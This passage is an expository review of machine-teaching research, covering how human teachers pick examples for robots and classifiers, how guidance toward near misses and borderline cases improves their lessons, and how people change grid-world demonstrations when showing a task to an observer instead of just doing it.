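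| 100 | 33 | 0.99 | 50% | 49% | 49% |

As the number of features grows, the formula puts the best first pair of examples closer to the ends of the scale, but the choice of pair matters less. With 100 features, the learner will almost certainly pick the wrong feature whatever the teacher shows first.

### Moving towards the boundary

More cards help because an irrelevant feature is less likely to match all the labels by coincidence. With one positive and one negative card, brightness always separates the labels, because any two photographs will differ in brightness. With two of each, it separates them only one time in three. The chance falls to one in ten with three of each and one in 35 with four of each.

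Once the learner has ruled out most of the wrong features, it mainly needs to locate the threshold, and borderline cards are the most useful for that. With ten features, the best positive example moves from 0.94 in the first pair of cards to about 0.82 in the second, 0.70 in the third and 0.61 in the fourth. So the ideal teacher has not quite reached the boundary even after eight cards, roughly the average length of a lesson in the experiment.

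Khan and colleagues compared this path with the gap between the innermost graspable and ungraspable objects on people's cards. The two narrowed at roughly the same rate for some values of d, the number of features. This is weak support for the theory, because nobody knows how many features the teachers had in mind, and because an extra card can never widen the gap. If the boundary is in the middle of the scale, eight cards picked at random leave an average gap of about 0.22, almost the same as the 0.21 that the theory gives for ten features.

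### Whether people reasoned this way

Extreme examples are a good choice for the learner in the theorem, but the participants may not have had this learner in mind, and the experiment gave them some reason to imagine a different one. After the sorting, the researchers asked participants to leave the room so that the robot could examine the cards on the table. The researchers wanted them to think that the robot knew where each object lay on the scale. A teacher who believed this should have started at the boundary, because the robot would have had only one feature to consider. Khan and colleagues suggest that people may still have assumed, perhaps subconsciously, that the robot saw objects as people do.

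The interviews don't settle the matter either. Someone who wants to start with "clear examples" may be thinking of all the features that could confuse a learner, may be unsure about the borderline objects, or may be used to explaining things this way.

Zhu and his colleagues also assumed a teacher who looks only at the relevant feature and has to choose from a random collection of objects. A better teacher would choose two objects that are alike in every respect except graspability, such as two plain white boxes, one just too big for a hand. Two cards would then be enough, because no irrelevant feature could explain the labels. Zhu acknowledged this in his slides, but noted that people do not teach in this way, which is why the theory uses the more limited teacher. The assumption is reasonable for a table of 29 assorted photographs, where closely matched pairs would be hard to find, but it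 means the extremes are the best choice only for a teacher who ignores everything else about the cards.

More than half of the participants did not use the theorem's strategy of showing a positive and a negative example together. Some swept along the row, showing several objects with the same label first, so a learner had no evidence of where the boundary was until they crossed it. They may have worked along the row because the cards already lay in order on the table. Khan and colleagues left this linear strategy, and the strategy of showing only positive examples, for later work.

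### Objects with a single feature

The theory predicts that teachers will start at the boundary if objects differ in only one way. In his 2012 talk, Zhu reported a test of this prediction in which 32 people taught with lines instead of photographs of objects.

| Strategy | Graspable objects (31 people) | Lines (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the boundary | 0% | 56% |
| Extremes first | 48% | 19% |
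| Sweep along the row | 42% | 25% |
| Positive cases only | 10% | 0% |

The change from none to more than half is large, and it shows that people don't always avoid borderline cases. It fits the prediction, although 44% of the teachers still started elsewhere when, according to the theory, they had no reason to.

The number of features may not be the only cause, because lines and household objects also differ in how sharp the boundary is. A person can see that one line is longer than another, but may hesitate over whether a cat is graspable, and some participants in the robot experiment gave labels near the boundary in mixed order. People may have avoided borderline objects because they did not trust their own labels. Zhu's slides contain too little detail about the procedure to help separate these explanations. A better test would vary only the number of irrelevant features, with the same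 relevant feature and an equally sharp boundary throughout.

### Learners who benefit from clear examples

Pashler and Mozer, in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (2013), made a similar comparison, but with learners. They trained people either on the hard examples that would appear in the test or on exaggerated examples that usually became harder during training. When people had to tell slightly longer lines from slightly shorter ones, starting with exaggerated examples gave no clear benefit in the final test.

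The researchers then used the same lengths for the horns of cartoon demons. The demons also varied at random in eye size, brightness and whether they had a nose, and learners had to work out what separated "Old World" from "New World" demons. Those who started with exaggerated horns scored 69% in the test, while those who had only hard examples scored 49%, no better than guessing. In another experiment, the researchers told everyone halfway through training that horn height was what mattered. The advantage disappeared, with scores of 69.5% and 75.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

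Khan and colleagues' theory implies this pattern, so clear examples seem to help people find the relevant feature. But Pashler and Mozer thought it more plausible that people keep an error-prone tally of how each feature varies with the labels, and that a large difference is easier to notice despite the errors. People who learn this way would benefit from extreme examples even if they did not pick rules at random from a version space.

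Human learners can benefit from clear examples even when there is only one feature. Patil, Zhu and colleagues trained 600 people to sort lines into two categories by length (*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, 2014). Each person saw 20 training lines and then sorted 60 more without feedback. People whose training lines were all close to the boundary did worse than people whose lines were far from it or spread out. They even did worse than people who had random lines with some misleading labels. Eyesight can't explain this, because 97% of the participants could tell which of the two borderline lines was longer when they saw them side by side.

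Patil and colleagues attribute the result to memory. People seem to judge a new line by recalling a few similar ones, and when the training lines are all similar, they easily recall one from the wrong category. A simulated learner with this limit had an error of 24.5% after training far from the boundary and 39.7% after training close to it. A simulated learner with a much greater capacity had an error of 21.6% in both cases. Its error depended on whether the innermost examples on each side were equally far from the boundary, not on how far away they were.

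*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) calculates how far from the boundary a teacher should place two examples when the learner has imperfect eyesight. It adds a penalty of k divided by the distance between the examples, to represent the extra effort of telling close examples apart. The best two examples are then exactly k apart, with the boundary midway between them.

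The teachers in the semicircle experiments also preferred clear cases, and they ordered their examples much as many of the robot's teachers did. *Teaching by Examples* (Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues, 1997) found that a typical lesson began with several ideal members of the category, followed by an ideal non-member and then borderline cases. In a test with 60 learners, this order worked better than lessons that emphasized the borders. The robot's teachers may therefore have been using a method that works for human learners. Khan and colleagues could not check this directly because nobody in their study taught the same cards to a person.

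A clear example can be a typical one rather than an extreme one. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach trainees about an imaginary species whose members varied gradually between two forms. When people could show only one creature, they most often chose the one halfway between the forms, although some preferred one end or the other. When they could show two or three, they chose more from the ends. All the creatures belonged to the species, so people did not have to teach a boundary with another category. For graspability, the clearest example is also the most extreme, so the robot experiment cannot distinguish a preference for typical cases from a preference for extreme ones.

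Many programs need borderline examples more than people do. Pashler and Mozer point out that a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting items into categories, sets the boundary between categories by the examples closest to that boundary. If it sorts objects by graspability alone, the toothbrush and the building no longer affect the boundary once the teacher shows it objects that are nearer.

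## Teaching a program to recognise faces, animals and gestures

If people avoid borderline examples out of habit, a few instructions might be enough to change their choices. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested this in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, which reports four experiments with 280 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some chose examples as they saw fit, while others received guidance on how to teach their particular program.

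### The shortest lesson for an angry face

The first experiment used cartoon faces with up to 16 features, such as the shape of the brows or the mouth, each of which had two values. People taught a virtual robot to recognise a category of face, defined by a list of required values. An "angry face", for example, has brows with raised outer ends and a mouth that turns down, and the other features don't matter.

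The robot's version space starts with every possible list. Each of the 16 features may have to take one value, have to take the other, or not matter, so there are 3^16 lists, or about 43 million. A teacher can single out the right one using four faces.

The teacher begins with any angry face. Each feature now either has to take the value shown or doesn't matter, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possible lists of required features. The next face is also angry but has all 14 irrelevant features reversed. Since a face can be angry with either value of these features, none of them can be on the list. Four lists remain: brows and mouth, brows alone, mouth alone, and the empty list, under which every face counts as angry.

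The last two faces are near misses, which fall just outside the category. According to *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), Winston introduced near misses to machine learning in 1970, using concepts such as an arch. A tower of cubes is a far miss, but a roof on two touching pillars is a near miss because it lacks only the gap between them. Each near miss for the angry face has one wrong feature, the brows in one and the mouth in the other. A face with both features wrong would rule out only the empty list, since the robot could not determine which feature put the face outside the category.

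| Face shown | Label | Lists left | Share of all faces on which the lists agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any angry face | angry | 65,536 | almost none |
| The same face with the 14 irrelevant features reversed | angry | 4 | 25% |
| Near miss with the wrong brows | not angry | 2 | 75% |
| Near miss with the wrong mouth | not angry | 1 | 100% |

With n features, of which r are required, the shortest lesson has min(n + 1, r + 2) examples. It normally consists of two positive examples and r near misses. If every feature is required, there are no optional features to reverse in a second positive example, so one is enough alongside the near misses. The angry face needs min(17, 4) = 4 examples, and a category with eight required features out of 16 needs 10.

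Goldman and Kearns proved that no shorter lesson works. If the teacher shows only r − 1 negative examples, each one doesn't match at least one required feature. A list containing one such feature for each example fits everything the learner has seen but is missing at least one required feature, so the learner can't rule out this wrong list.

### Lessons with and without instructions

In the experiment, 160 people taught categories with two, four or eight required features. The screen highlighted the required features and the program labelled every face correctly, so teachers could not mislabel a face, though they could choose an unhelpful one. Teachers could also test the robot on any face. It gave an answer only if all the lists in its version space agreed, and otherwise said it was not sure.

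Half of the teachers received the steps of the optimal lesson in everyday language. The others did not, but Cakmak and Thomaz promised extra pay to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 80 | 80 |
| Singled out the category | 17 | 41 |
| Did so with an optimal lesson | 1 | 17 |
| Robot's average accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

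An accuracy of 0.39 means that the robot got 39% of faces right and was unsure about the other 61%. It never guessed, so it made no mistakes. A program that guessed would have scored higher after the same lesson.

A lesson can also be nearly complete without singling out the category. If the category has eight required features and the teacher has shown only the two best positive examples, the robot can classify just one face in 256. One near miss raises this to just over half. After three, the robot can classify 88% of faces, although 32 possible lists of required features remain. Some of the 39 guided teachers who never singled out the category may therefore have given nearly complete lessons.

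The one unguided teacher who gave an optimal lesson had worked out the method, and reported showing "examples of everything changing but the key elements" before changing only those elements. One other unguided teacher described the whole method but did not carry it out perfectly, and 18 described at least two of its steps. About a quarter of the unguided teachers therefore understood at least part of the method.

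Testing the robot also helped. Sixteen unguided teachers said that they used tests as part of their strategy, and some said that they showed a face as an example only when the robot was unsure about it. The robot is unsure only when its remaining lists give different labels, so the correct label always rules some of them out. A teacher can therefore find informative examples without knowing how the robot learns. But each example may rule out only a few lists, and the unguided teachers' lessons took longer, partly because they ran more tests.

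Near misses were the hardest part of the guidance. Fourteen of the 80 guided teachers reported trouble following the instructions, and all of them mentioned this step. To make the next near miss, a teacher has to restore the feature they just changed and then change one they have not yet tried. One teacher found it "a little hard to remember which ones had I switched already". Although 57 teachers reported no problems, only 17 followed the instructions perfectly, so others made mistakes without noticing. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that storing earlier examples in the interface would help.

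Many teachers changed features one at a time, even when the features were irrelevant. For the angry face, teaching this way could take 14 examples to show what a single face can. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that this method may suit a human learner, who could lose track if many things changed at once.

### Advice to use borderline cases

Step-by-step instructions require someone to know the optimal lesson. In the second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz gave 40 new teachers looser advice, which was to make the angry faces as different from one another as possible and the other faces almost angry. Every face in the optimal lesson fits this description, but the advice doesn't specify how many faces to show or in what order.

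These teachers did better than the unguided teachers but worse than those with step-by-step instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz compared them with the groups from the first experiment, so differences between the two sets of recruits may have affected the result. Several teachers did not know how many faces to show or when to stop. When the category had eight required features, the group took slightly longer and asked more questions than the unguided teachers.

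Teachers can use the same advice when nobody has a practical method for finding the optimal lesson. In the third experiment, 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals, using 25 photographs of each. The program stored each labelled photograph and gave a new one the label of the most similar stored photograph. It compared photographs only by their colours and where those colours appeared, and the researchers explained this to the teachers. They also advised half of the teachers to choose varied photographs that were easy to confuse with the other category.

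Unguided teachers mostly relied on a few typical polar bears. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) reports that non-experts teaching an image classifier also preferred clear, representative examples. Guided teachers chose more varied bears, and more often picked other animals in snow or seals against blue water. After five examples, their programs were almost perfect. They were more accurate than the unguided teachers' programs, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

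The difference disappeared by the end of the lessons. With only 50 photographs to choose from, unguided teachers eventually showed enough of them to make their programs nearly perfect too. The advice helped teachers reach that result with fewer examples and in less time.

Some guided teachers also chose a panda, which was not a borderline case for this program. People see a panda as similar to a polar bear because both are bears, but the program used only colour. The teachers knew this and still judged similarity partly by other features.

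Even the most borderline photographs were not quite the best choice. One particular pair, a polar bear and another animal, would have been enough to sort all 50 photographs correctly. A computer found this pair by trying out examples on the program, but a person could hardly find it by eye because the program describes each photograph with 2,688 numbers. Borderline photographs were a good substitute because people could recognise them.

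In the fourth experiment, 40 teachers made their own examples, drawing shapes with a mouse to teach a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha. The researchers advised half of them to vary their alphas, include some that barely counted, and draw other shapes that were nearly alphas. They then tested the programs on drawings of seven Greek letters by 20 other people. The guided teachers gave shorter lessons on average, and their programs were significantly more accurate at the end. The benefit may have lasted because these teachers had no small set of ready-made examples to work through.

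Four of the 20 unguided teachers described the same approach when asked about their strategy, compared with two of 80 in the face experiment. People may think of near misses more easily when drawing a familiar letter than when setting 16 features on a screen.

People cannot place near misses as exactly as a computer can. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) studies a learner that receives each example with a similar one from the other category. The learner needs far fewer examples if the contrasting one is always as close as possible to the original, but the paper assumes that the contrast may become less exact as the original gets further from the boundary. Under this assumption, contrasts help most when the original is a borderline case, which supports the advice to draw some alphas that barely count.

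### Sharing the choice with the learner

Cakmak and Thomaz had already seen people struggle with near misses when teaching a physical robot. In their 2010 paper *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, 24 people taught a robot called Simon to recognise a "house", which was a pink paper triangle on top of a paper square. The square's colour and the sizes of both shapes did not matter. With three of the six features required, the shortest lesson has five examples, which reduce the version space from 64 concepts after the first example to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

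Almost everyone began with a house, but only two people ever showed a house that differed from earlier ones in all three irrelevant features. Six people ruled out every concept but the right one, using nearly 11 examples on average, but 14 taught Simon well enough for it to classify every object correctly. Simon answered by majority vote among the remaining concepts, so two well-chosen houses were enough for it to classify everything correctly. For Simon, the near misses mainly ruled out concepts that no longer affected its answers.

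In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon to recognise a house and then an "ice cream" (a circle above a yellow triangle). Before the second lesson, the researchers asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the optimal method to the other ten.

Asking people to be efficient hardly changed the kinds of examples they chose. Some stopped giving examples too soon, and only two of the ten gave examples that singled out the concept. These people had just practised and were trying to teach efficiently, so their poor choices probably did not come from a lack of effort.

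Of the ten who learned the optimal method, three singled out the concept, and only one did so in five examples. Seven chose the positive examples correctly, but a third of the group's examples were negative ones from which Simon learned nothing new. People often changed the same feature again instead of moving on to the next. For example, once Simon has learned that an ice cream can't have a pink bottom piece, the teacher doesn't need to show that it can't have a green one. This mistake wasn't possible in the face experiment, because each feature had only two values.

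Guided teachers also spent longer on each step, about 18 seconds compared with 11 for those who had only been asked to be efficient. But they needed fewer steps, so Cakmak and Thomaz estimated that guided teachers could get Simon to classify everything correctly in 56 seconds instead of 80. These figures are rough because each group had only ten people.

A learner can produce near misses for itself by changing one feature of a known positive example and asking for the label. But it can't reverse all the irrelevant features at once, because it hasn't yet identified them. A learner that has seen one angry face and asks about each feature in turn needs 16 questions. No other method guarantees fewer, because 65,536 lists remain and, in the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of them. If the teacher first shows the second angry face, the learner needs only two questions.

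In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), ten teachers gave the two positive examples and then pressed a button marked "Any questions?" to let the learner choose what to ask. All ten gave lessons that singled out the concept and were as short as possible or nearly so. Another ten teachers, who could use the button as they liked but had no guidance, did not teach optimally.

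Sharing the choice removed the steps that were hard to remember. It also showed teachers when to stop, because the learner eventually ran out of questions. Letting teachers decide when to hear a question helps too. In an earlier experiment by Cakmak and colleagues, people often found constant questions annoying, and the questions made it harder to keep track of what the robot had learned.

### Telling teachers what the robot learned

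Besides guidance on what to do, teachers may need to know whether a lesson is working, and they usually have to judge this from the learner's behaviour. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on robot teaching. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people still adjusted their demonstrations to suit it because its gaze and responses made it seem to be learning.

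In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried telling teachers how far their intentions differed from what a virtual robot had learned. In the study, 150 people taught the robot concepts for a sudoku-like puzzle, using tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. In each of 25 turns, the teacher showed it three tokens. If all three were blue, the robot learned the concept "blue". If they had three different shapes, it learned that shapes can be unique. Teachers were not told these rules.

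Each turn, the teacher also wrote down what they meant to teach, in at most ten words. The robot could not use this text, but a language model compared it with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended / all concepts learned)

If a teacher wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, and the robot learns only "small", the mismatch is 1. It is also 1 if the robot learns nothing. However, the formula ignores intended concepts that the robot misses. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher tries to teach different shapes and different colours, and the robot learns only the colours. The formula gives a mismatch of 0, but Richter and colleagues report 0.5, so it is unclear exactly how they calculated the feedback.

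One group of 50 received feedback based on the average mismatch so far. Another group heard only whether the robot had learned anything in the last turn, and a third group received neither. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn.

| Feedback | Average number of concepts taught, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Mismatch with the teacher's intention | 10.52 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 |
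| Neither | 8.88 |

Mismatch feedback was clearly better than giving neither kind of feedback (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the simpler feedback is much less certain. That difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, which counts only improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

The questionnaire does not support Richter and colleagues' view that the faster teaching is a sign that people understood the robot better. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mismatch group averaged 2.06 for the statement that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, slightly lower than the other groups. Average frustration was above 4 in all three groups.

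Richter and colleagues suggest another explanation. With the simpler feedback, a teacher who meant to convey one concept but accidentally conveyed another still received a positive response, which could encourage a wrong idea of how the robot learned. Mismatch feedback was less likely to reward such accidents, so it may have steered people away from bad strategies without giving them an explanation they could put into words.

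### What guidance costs

Someone who knows how the learner works has to write the guidance. For the face robot, the same instructions suit every category defined by a list of required features, so they have to be written only once, but a different kind of learner needs different instructions.

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) wrote guidance for people teaching a program that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from routes across a map. They advised teachers to show routes that had other good options nearby, because choosing between close alternatives reveals more about what matters. Of 40 guided teachers, 17 chose an optimal set of routes, compared with 5 of 40 without guidance. Some of the others assumed that the longest route would be the most informative.

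Even the advice to vary positive examples does not suit every learner. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found that a robot arm learned better from consistent demonstrations. In simulation, varying the path, grip or timing reduced the robot's later success rate by an average of 70 percentage points, even though every demonstration completed the task.

Writing step-by-step instructions also requires a known optimal lesson, and researchers have worked these out for only a few kinds of concept. Goldman and Kearns give exact results for lists of required features and for d-dimensional rectangles, which need 2 + 2d examples. For several other classes, they give only upper and lower limits on the number of examples. They also show that finding the shortest lesson is in general as hard as set cover, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the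 available sets as possible. No known method solves every large case of this problem quickly.

A computer can often find a good lesson by repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining concepts. People would struggle to follow this method because they would have to simulate the learner and compare every possible example. Advice such as "use borderline cases" is easier to follow but less precise.

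When researchers know the right answer for a practice task, they can use it to train teachers for other tasks. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices score a robot arm's movements. During practice, half of them saw the ideal score next to their own. Even a movement that reached the target could receive the lowest ideal score if it was large, because the formula penalized large movements to protect the robot. The training improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on another skill for which the teachers had received no guidance.

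Teachers may not discover such rules through practice alone. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), most unguided teachers varied the direction, but not the size, of the movements they showed a robot.

In a 2026 study, Sun and colleagues tested four styles of demonstration on the robot's learning program and chose the one that produced the best performance, so they did not need a known optimal lesson. They then trained ten novices to demonstrate in this style, using a headset that displayed the path, grip and speed to aim for. Ten others practised the same amount without these cues.

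Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without help. Robots that learned from the trained group had success rates that were higher by an average of 63 percentage points when handling blocks and 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the trained group still had a 24-point advantage on a task with an obstacle and a 39-point advantage with unfamiliar fruit.

These teachers could use what they had learned on new tasks, so they don't necessarily need guidance again for every lesson. But the robot used the same learning program throughout, so the study does not test whether the trained teachers would also do better with a different program, or whether their new habits would get in the way. Guidance for people who compare a model's outputs might likewise stop helping, or get in the way, if the method of learning from those comparisons changed.

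## Demonstrating a task in a grid world

A demonstration has to get something done as well as teach. Someone who shows a friend the way to the station still has to get there, and the easiest route may not be the easiest to remember. Ho and colleagues studied this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) by asking some people to complete tasks on a small grid and others to show a partner what the task was.

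### Doing, observing and showing

Their model begins with a literal teacher, who just does the task. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act well but imperfectly, and the model applies this assumption to the teacher's moves one at a time. The value of a move is the most reward the teacher can still collect after making it, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

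Next, an observer who is a literal learner sees the path and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward.

Finally, a person who wants to show the task works out what this observer would conclude from each possible path, and chooses a path with probability proportional to P(reward | path)^α. This formula does not penalize longer paths, so a long detour is as likely to be chosen as a short one if the observer would learn as much from it. To keep the calculation manageable, Ho and colleagues considered only paths that someone doing the task might conceivably take, up to a fixed length.

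### A grid with two goals

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove that a person demonstrating the task will prefer one of two equally short routes. On a grid three squares wide and two high, the person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the reward is either at X, in the top left corner, or at Y, in the top right. To reach X, the person can go left and then up, or up and then left.

The proof relies on two conditions, which together make the outer route (left, then up) better evidence for X than the inner route. First, someone heading for X must take the outer route at least as often as the inner one. Second, someone heading for Y who ends up at X by mistake must be more likely to have taken the inner route.

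For example, suppose a person makes a best move 80% of the time, choosing at random with equal probability if two moves are equally good. The other 20% of the time, they pick one of the four directions at random, which adds 5 percentage points to the probability of each. The observer initially considers X and Y equally likely.

| Route to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Belief in X after one move | Belief in X after both moves |
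|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.3825 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 90% | 99.4% |
| Up, then left | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.3825 | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 50% | 94.4% |

The outer route makes the goal fairly clear after one move, while the first move of the inner route suits both goals equally well. But the difference is small by the end of the path, because the person has reached X either way. With α = 1, someone showing the task would therefore take the outer route 50% of the time and the inner one 47%. With α = 10, they would take the outer route 62% of the time and the inner one 38%.

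### Choosing the clearer route

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to move around a grid with three possible goals, and analysed the data of 59. People in both the doing and showing groups learned where the reward was. Those in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching it. Those in the showing group had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

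For two of the goals, the model favours one route over another of the same length. One of these goals was up and to the right of the start. Going up first was clearer, because going right first could also have meant that the person was heading for a different goal. Each goal came up three times. The showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group (p < 0.001).

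People therefore changed their routes for an observer, but they still took the less clear route about 40% of the time. The showing group was also more likely to zigzag towards the third goal, although the model predicted no difference between the groups. They changed direction more than once in 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal, which lay diagonally from the start.

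In the conference's published reviews of the paper (NIPS, 2016), one reviewer asked whether the clearer routes had helped anyone. The paper gives no results for partners in this game. A partner who watched to the end would have seen where the person stopped, so the choice of route may have made little difference.

### Showing which tiles are safe

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and people lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. This gave eight possible sets of rewards, and the end of a path alone did not reveal all the rewards in a set. Each person played a round with each set.

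People in both groups knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also expected a partner to watch their path and apply what they learned from it to a different grid, where the partner's points would add to the demonstrator's bonus. The quickest path might cross only white tiles, and a partner watching it would then learn little about the colours.

Ho and colleagues analysed the paths of 58 people, 29 in each group. The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group visited a wider variety of coloured tiles, and stayed on safe colours even when they could have moved to white. They also returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group.

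Going back makes sense if the observer treats each step as new evidence. Suppose someone choosing between a white tile and an orange one steps on orange half the time if it is safe and one time in ten if it is dangerous. Each step onto orange then multiplies the odds that orange is safe by five. An observer who starts out 50% sure that orange is safe would be 83% sure after one step, 96% after two and 99% after three.

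One reviewer wondered whether people in the showing group were just moving more randomly, which would also make their paths more varied. In the published paper, Ho and colleagues checked this by fitting a model of someone who only does the task but may move as randomly as needed to match the paths. The model of showing still described the showing group's paths better, while the model of doing better described the doing group's paths.

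However, people lost no points for crossing safe tiles or taking extra steps, so the two groups won about the same number of points despite these detours. The experiment shows that people will make a demonstration more informative when they lose nothing by it, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to do so.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program that was not designed to account for teaching. The rewards it inferred were still closer to the true ones when it learned from the showing group's paths. The same was true for paths that the two models generated.

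This result is important for AI because it means teachers can help a literal learner without anyone redesigning it. But the researchers measured how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, not how many points the program would have scored by acting on them. They also allowed the program to give a positive reward only to the goal tile. Without this rule, it might have inferred a positive reward for orange tiles because people kept returning to them.

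### What human observers learned

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the same paths to new people. The 58 demonstrators had each made one demonstration in each of eight rounds, for a total of 464. Each observer watched one demonstration, judged whether each colour was safe, and gained or lost five cents per answer. Some observers were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. The researchers varied this information independently of the type of demonstration, so some observers who expected teaching saw a path from the doing group.

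Paths from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. For example, that would raise an accuracy of 75% to about 82%. Telling observers that their partner was teaching multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise 75% to about 77%.

As with the even numbers, an observer who expects teaching can learn from what the partner avoids. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the goal, one over a white tile and one over an orange tile. Someone who is only doing the task is equally likely to take either route if orange is safe, and takes the white one if orange is dangerous. An observer who sees them take the white route should therefore think there is a two-thirds chance that orange is dangerous. But if a teacher would always have crossed orange to show that it was safe, the observer can be certain that orange is dangerous.

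The information about teaching raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the 3.3 points that came from watching a better demonstration. But it improved their accuracy much less than the better demonstration did.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) includes these results in a longer study of how people communicate through demonstrations. Its first experiment reanalyzes the data from the 2016 paper's 58 demonstrators, so it is not a replication. Both literal and pragmatic model observers learned more from the showing group's paths.

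### Taking risks to show what will happen

The later model also accounts for the cost of a demonstration. In the 2018 version, the demonstrator values each step by

reward for showing = reward from the task + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the truth

Here κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about informing the observer. If κ = 10, raising the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth three points. The demonstrator would take a detour that loses one point to do this, but not one that loses five.

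In a new experiment for the 2020 paper, people could lose points by teaching. Eighty people crossed grids, losing one point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a person over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. If a jump fell short, the person landed on the next tile, even if it was red. All 80 knew whether their jumpers were strong or weak, but 41 also had to show a partner which kind they had, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

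Jumping over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one. If walking around the tile takes five extra steps, jumping is worthwhile only with a strong jumper. The attempt therefore suggests that the jumper is strong, even if the jump fails. An observer who considered only that the jump failed would put the probability of a strong jumper at 25%. If the observer also knew that people take this risk 90% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% with weak ones, the probability would be 75%.

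Ho and colleagues simulated two kinds of demonstrators. One kind assumed that the observer would think about why they jumped, while the other assumed that the observer would only look at what happened. Both kinds jumped more often than someone just doing the task, but only the first kind took more risky jumps. The people who had to show the jumpers' strength also made more jumps, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. They seem to have expected their partners to consider what they were trying to do.

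The evidence from fitting the model is less clear. The model described the doing group's behaviour better than a model without an observer did, although these people had nobody to inform. Some of its success with the showing group may therefore come from its greater flexibility. But the improvement was much larger for the showing group.

Another 320 people watched these demonstrations. Observers had more than double the odds of correctly identifying the jumpers as strong or weak when they saw paths from the showing group. This time, telling observers that the partner was trying to teach made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Ho and colleagues suggest that it had little room to help because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations differed so much in quality.

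### Copying a detour or learning from it

A detour that helps one learner can mislead another. Cakmak and Lopes distinguish between learning a policy directly from a teacher's actions and inferring the reward behind them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the usual form of direct learning, behaviour cloning. The program adjusts its policy to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible, given what it observes and the task, without inferring why the teacher chose them.

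Suppose a teacher reaches an orange tile, steps back to a purple one, returns to orange and then goes on to the goal. The teacher makes the extra loop to show that both colours are safe. A program that infers rewards can learn this and go straight to the goal next time. It can also apply what it learned to a new grid where the orange and purple tiles are in different places.

The teacher left the orange tile twice, once to go back and once to go on, so a copying program that chooses moves based only on its current square will go back half the time. It averages one loop, like the teacher, but one time in eight it makes three or more. If the program also uses its earlier moves, it can learn to make exactly one loop, but it still wastes two steps on every trip. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make it more likely to repeat the detour.

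Copying still works well when the learner only needs to perform the same task in the same setting. In that case, Ho and colleagues point out, the best demonstration is to do the task well and let the learner copy every action. Showing a task differs from just doing it when the learner has to use the knowledge elsewhere. A teacher who doesn't know which kind of program is learning could therefore make things worse by trying to be helpful.

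How people respond to an odd action can depend on whether the person doing it has addressed them. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2013 experiment in which Király, Csibra and Gergely had infants watch an adult turn on a light with her head. Her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. When she first got the infants' attention by looking at them and calling their names, they copied the head movement more often if her hands had been free. When she had not addressed them, the researchers found no such difference.

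Ho and colleagues' model explains this as an inference about what the adult wanted to convey. An adult with her hands full had to use her head, so the lesson is probably about turning on the light. An adult with free hands could have pressed the light with them, so if she is teaching, using her head is probably part of the lesson. The infants may have copied the head movement because they thought it mattered.

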